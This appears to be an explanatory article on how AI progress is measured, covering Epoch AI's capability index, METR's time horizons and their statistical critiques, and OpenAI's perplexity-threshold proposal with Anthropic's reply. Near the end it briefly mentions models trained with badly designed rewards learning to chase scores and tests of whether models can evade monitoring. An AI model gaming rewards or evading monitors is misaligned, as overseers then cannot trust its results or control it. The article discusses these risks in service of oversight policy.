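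Part of the argument concerns the logistic curve, whose formula determines how far apart two scores are in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and going from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis points out that other curves can fit benchmark scores about as well. One common asymmetric curve makes the second gap 1.4 times as large as the first, and its mirror image makes it 2.7 times as large. All three curves put the scores in the same order.

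Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the overall picture. Replacing each model's index value with its rank produces a similar plot, and the two measures correlate at about 0.97. But ranks depend on how many models companies release. A company that holds back a powerful model and releases it in one go raises the top rank by one, whereas releasing a hundred small improvements leading up to the same model would raise it by a hundred. Epoch AI checked for a related effect in its April study by drawing straight lines between record-setting releases and sampling them daily, so that a burst of releases would not count as faster progress. The study's conclusions did not change.

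A more serious difficulty is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of the day. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 had slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without a statistical penalty that pulls the estimates together. Many of the new benchmarks also tested mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models were built to do. If general ability rose steadily but the tests increasingly rewarded one kind of skill, the index would speed up when models with that skill arrived.

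The statistical model can separate changes in models from changes in benchmarks only by assuming that all benchmark curves have the same shape and differ only in position and slope. Lewis doubts this assumption and suggests that it may account for some of the 2024 acceleration. The evidence is circumstantial, as Lewis says. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2. Because WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark with a shallow slope, this result fits Lewis's explanation, but it fits Epoch AI's equally well.

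METR's time horizon may be distorted in a similar way. Its shortest tasks come mostly from one collection and most of its longer tasks from another, and the trend steepens at about the point where models move from the first to the second. Lewis suggests that the longer tasks separate models more sharply. If so, the index and the horizon share a distortion, and their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence than it seems.

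Epoch AI takes a different view, though it has not replied to Lewis directly. It describes the index as linear, so that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on it, and treats a change in slope as a sign of faster or slower progress. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in index points. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, the horizon would double about every 4.3 months if the index rose 14 points a year, and every 10 months if it rose 6 points a year.

 

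Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed a similar assumption in METR's method. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Outside that range, the relation was close to what METR had assumed. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

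This correction probably strengthens the case for an acceleration. By METR's figures, the horizon rose from about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and much of that rise was in the easy range. It then rose about twelvefold over the next year, in the range where gains are harder. If the easy range explained the whole speed-up, growth should have slowed once the horizon passed 30 minutes.

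### Twelve hours, or somewhere between 5 and 66

The size of a jump between two models depends heavily on the scale. Lewis gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. The gain of 426 minutes is larger than all previous AI progress combined when measured in minutes, but it is only about 1.3 doublings, compared with more than six between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

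It may also have been partly noise. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings. At one doubling every 131 days, the interval covers about 16 months of progress.

Opus 4.6 came out about ten weeks after Opus 4.5. If the horizon had kept doubling every 131 days, it would have risen from 4.9 hours to about 7, which is well inside the interval. The published estimates look like a sudden jump, but they are compatible with no change in the trend and also with a much bigger jump. The comparison between the two models is somewhat more precise than the interval suggests, because both attempted the same tasks.

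The upper limit is so far above the estimate because METR had few tasks that the latest models could not do. To estimate the length at which success falls to 50%, it needs plenty of tasks on both sides of that point. Increasing the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 lowered the upper limit for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. By May 2026, METR was labelling all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

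Better results on short tasks can also lower a model's estimated horizon. Lewis found that Opus 4.6's horizon would fall by about 25% if it had passed every short task it failed. The extra successes would make the fitted curve steeper, so it would drop to 50% at a shorter task length.

### Longer tasks in November 2026

METR's next update added tasks that take people much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The earlier doubling time was about four months, but the difference is weak evidence of further acceleration, because in January a change of tasks alone had altered the doubling time since 2023 by a larger amount.

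The update also included work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits Epoch AI's suspicion that gains are fastest in work that a computer can check.

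*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, tested how much the trend depends on the measure of how long people take to complete the tasks. METR treats these times as exact, although some are based on a few attempts and others are estimates. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

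The doubling time is more stable because an error that multiplies every human time by the same factor shifts the whole trend up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. For example, if the people who attempted the hardest tasks were unusually skilled, a task recorded as 10 hours might take a typical professional 20, even if the one-hour tasks were recorded correctly. Progress from a recorded 1 hour to 10 would then be 4.3 doublings instead of 3.3, and the doubling time would be 23% shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias without more data from METR.

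Company data provide a rougher check from outside the benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that AI agents reach 80% success on real research tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. By Naam's calculation, the OpenAI figure has also grown far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

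Both can be true. The table is based on a logistic curve drawn through OpenAI's two success rates for each month, assuming that every task in a group has that group's middle length.

| Success required | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The curve became flatter between the two months, so the 50% point moved a long way and the 80% point barely moved. These estimates are crude, especially the one at 80%, which lies far from the tasks in the data, and the mix of tasks may also have changed. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% on its own tasks, but on OpenAI's the pace of progress seems to depend on the success rate the analyst picks.

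### A limit set by perplexity

The choice of measure became a policy question in November 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers pass successive capability thresholds only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. It favours basing the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations, and calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so a perplexity threshold is equivalent to a threshold on loss.

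OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi observes that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and then a large improvement by GPT-6.2. On this measure, the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 barely shows, and the step comes in 2026.

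Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the data and publishes Anthropic's own, but explains that the loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the reply, gives Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

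| Model | Loss after the first stage | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning models o1 and o3 score far higher than GPT-4o on the index but have almost the same loss. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

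These figures also bear on Lewis's objection. GPT-4.5 was newer than o1 and had a lower loss, yet it ranks below o1 on the index. Stretching the scale can change the size of that gap but not the order of the two models, so this evidence that reasoning training has an effect does not require an interval scale. It still depends on which benchmarks the index includes.

Loss has a definite unit, unlike the index, but it can also produce artefacts. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 500. If its tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, splits the passage into 250 tokens, the average loss per token is 2.0. If another tokenizer splits it into 220, the same total gives 2.27. Developers can avoid this by dividing by the number of characters instead. Thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for the new tokenizer that came with GPT-4o, and reports that the philosopher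 Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little test text that its models had not been trained on.

Kaplan also expects that developers would game a limit on loss, and that the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to chase scores. Kaplan would rather combine several safeguards, including outside auditors, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and benchmarks such as the Epoch index that measure models after all their training.

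A limit on the index would need rules for recalculated scores. Epoch AI recalculates every score when new models and benchmarks come in, so a model's score may shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again. A model just below a fixed limit could cross it because someone added a benchmark.
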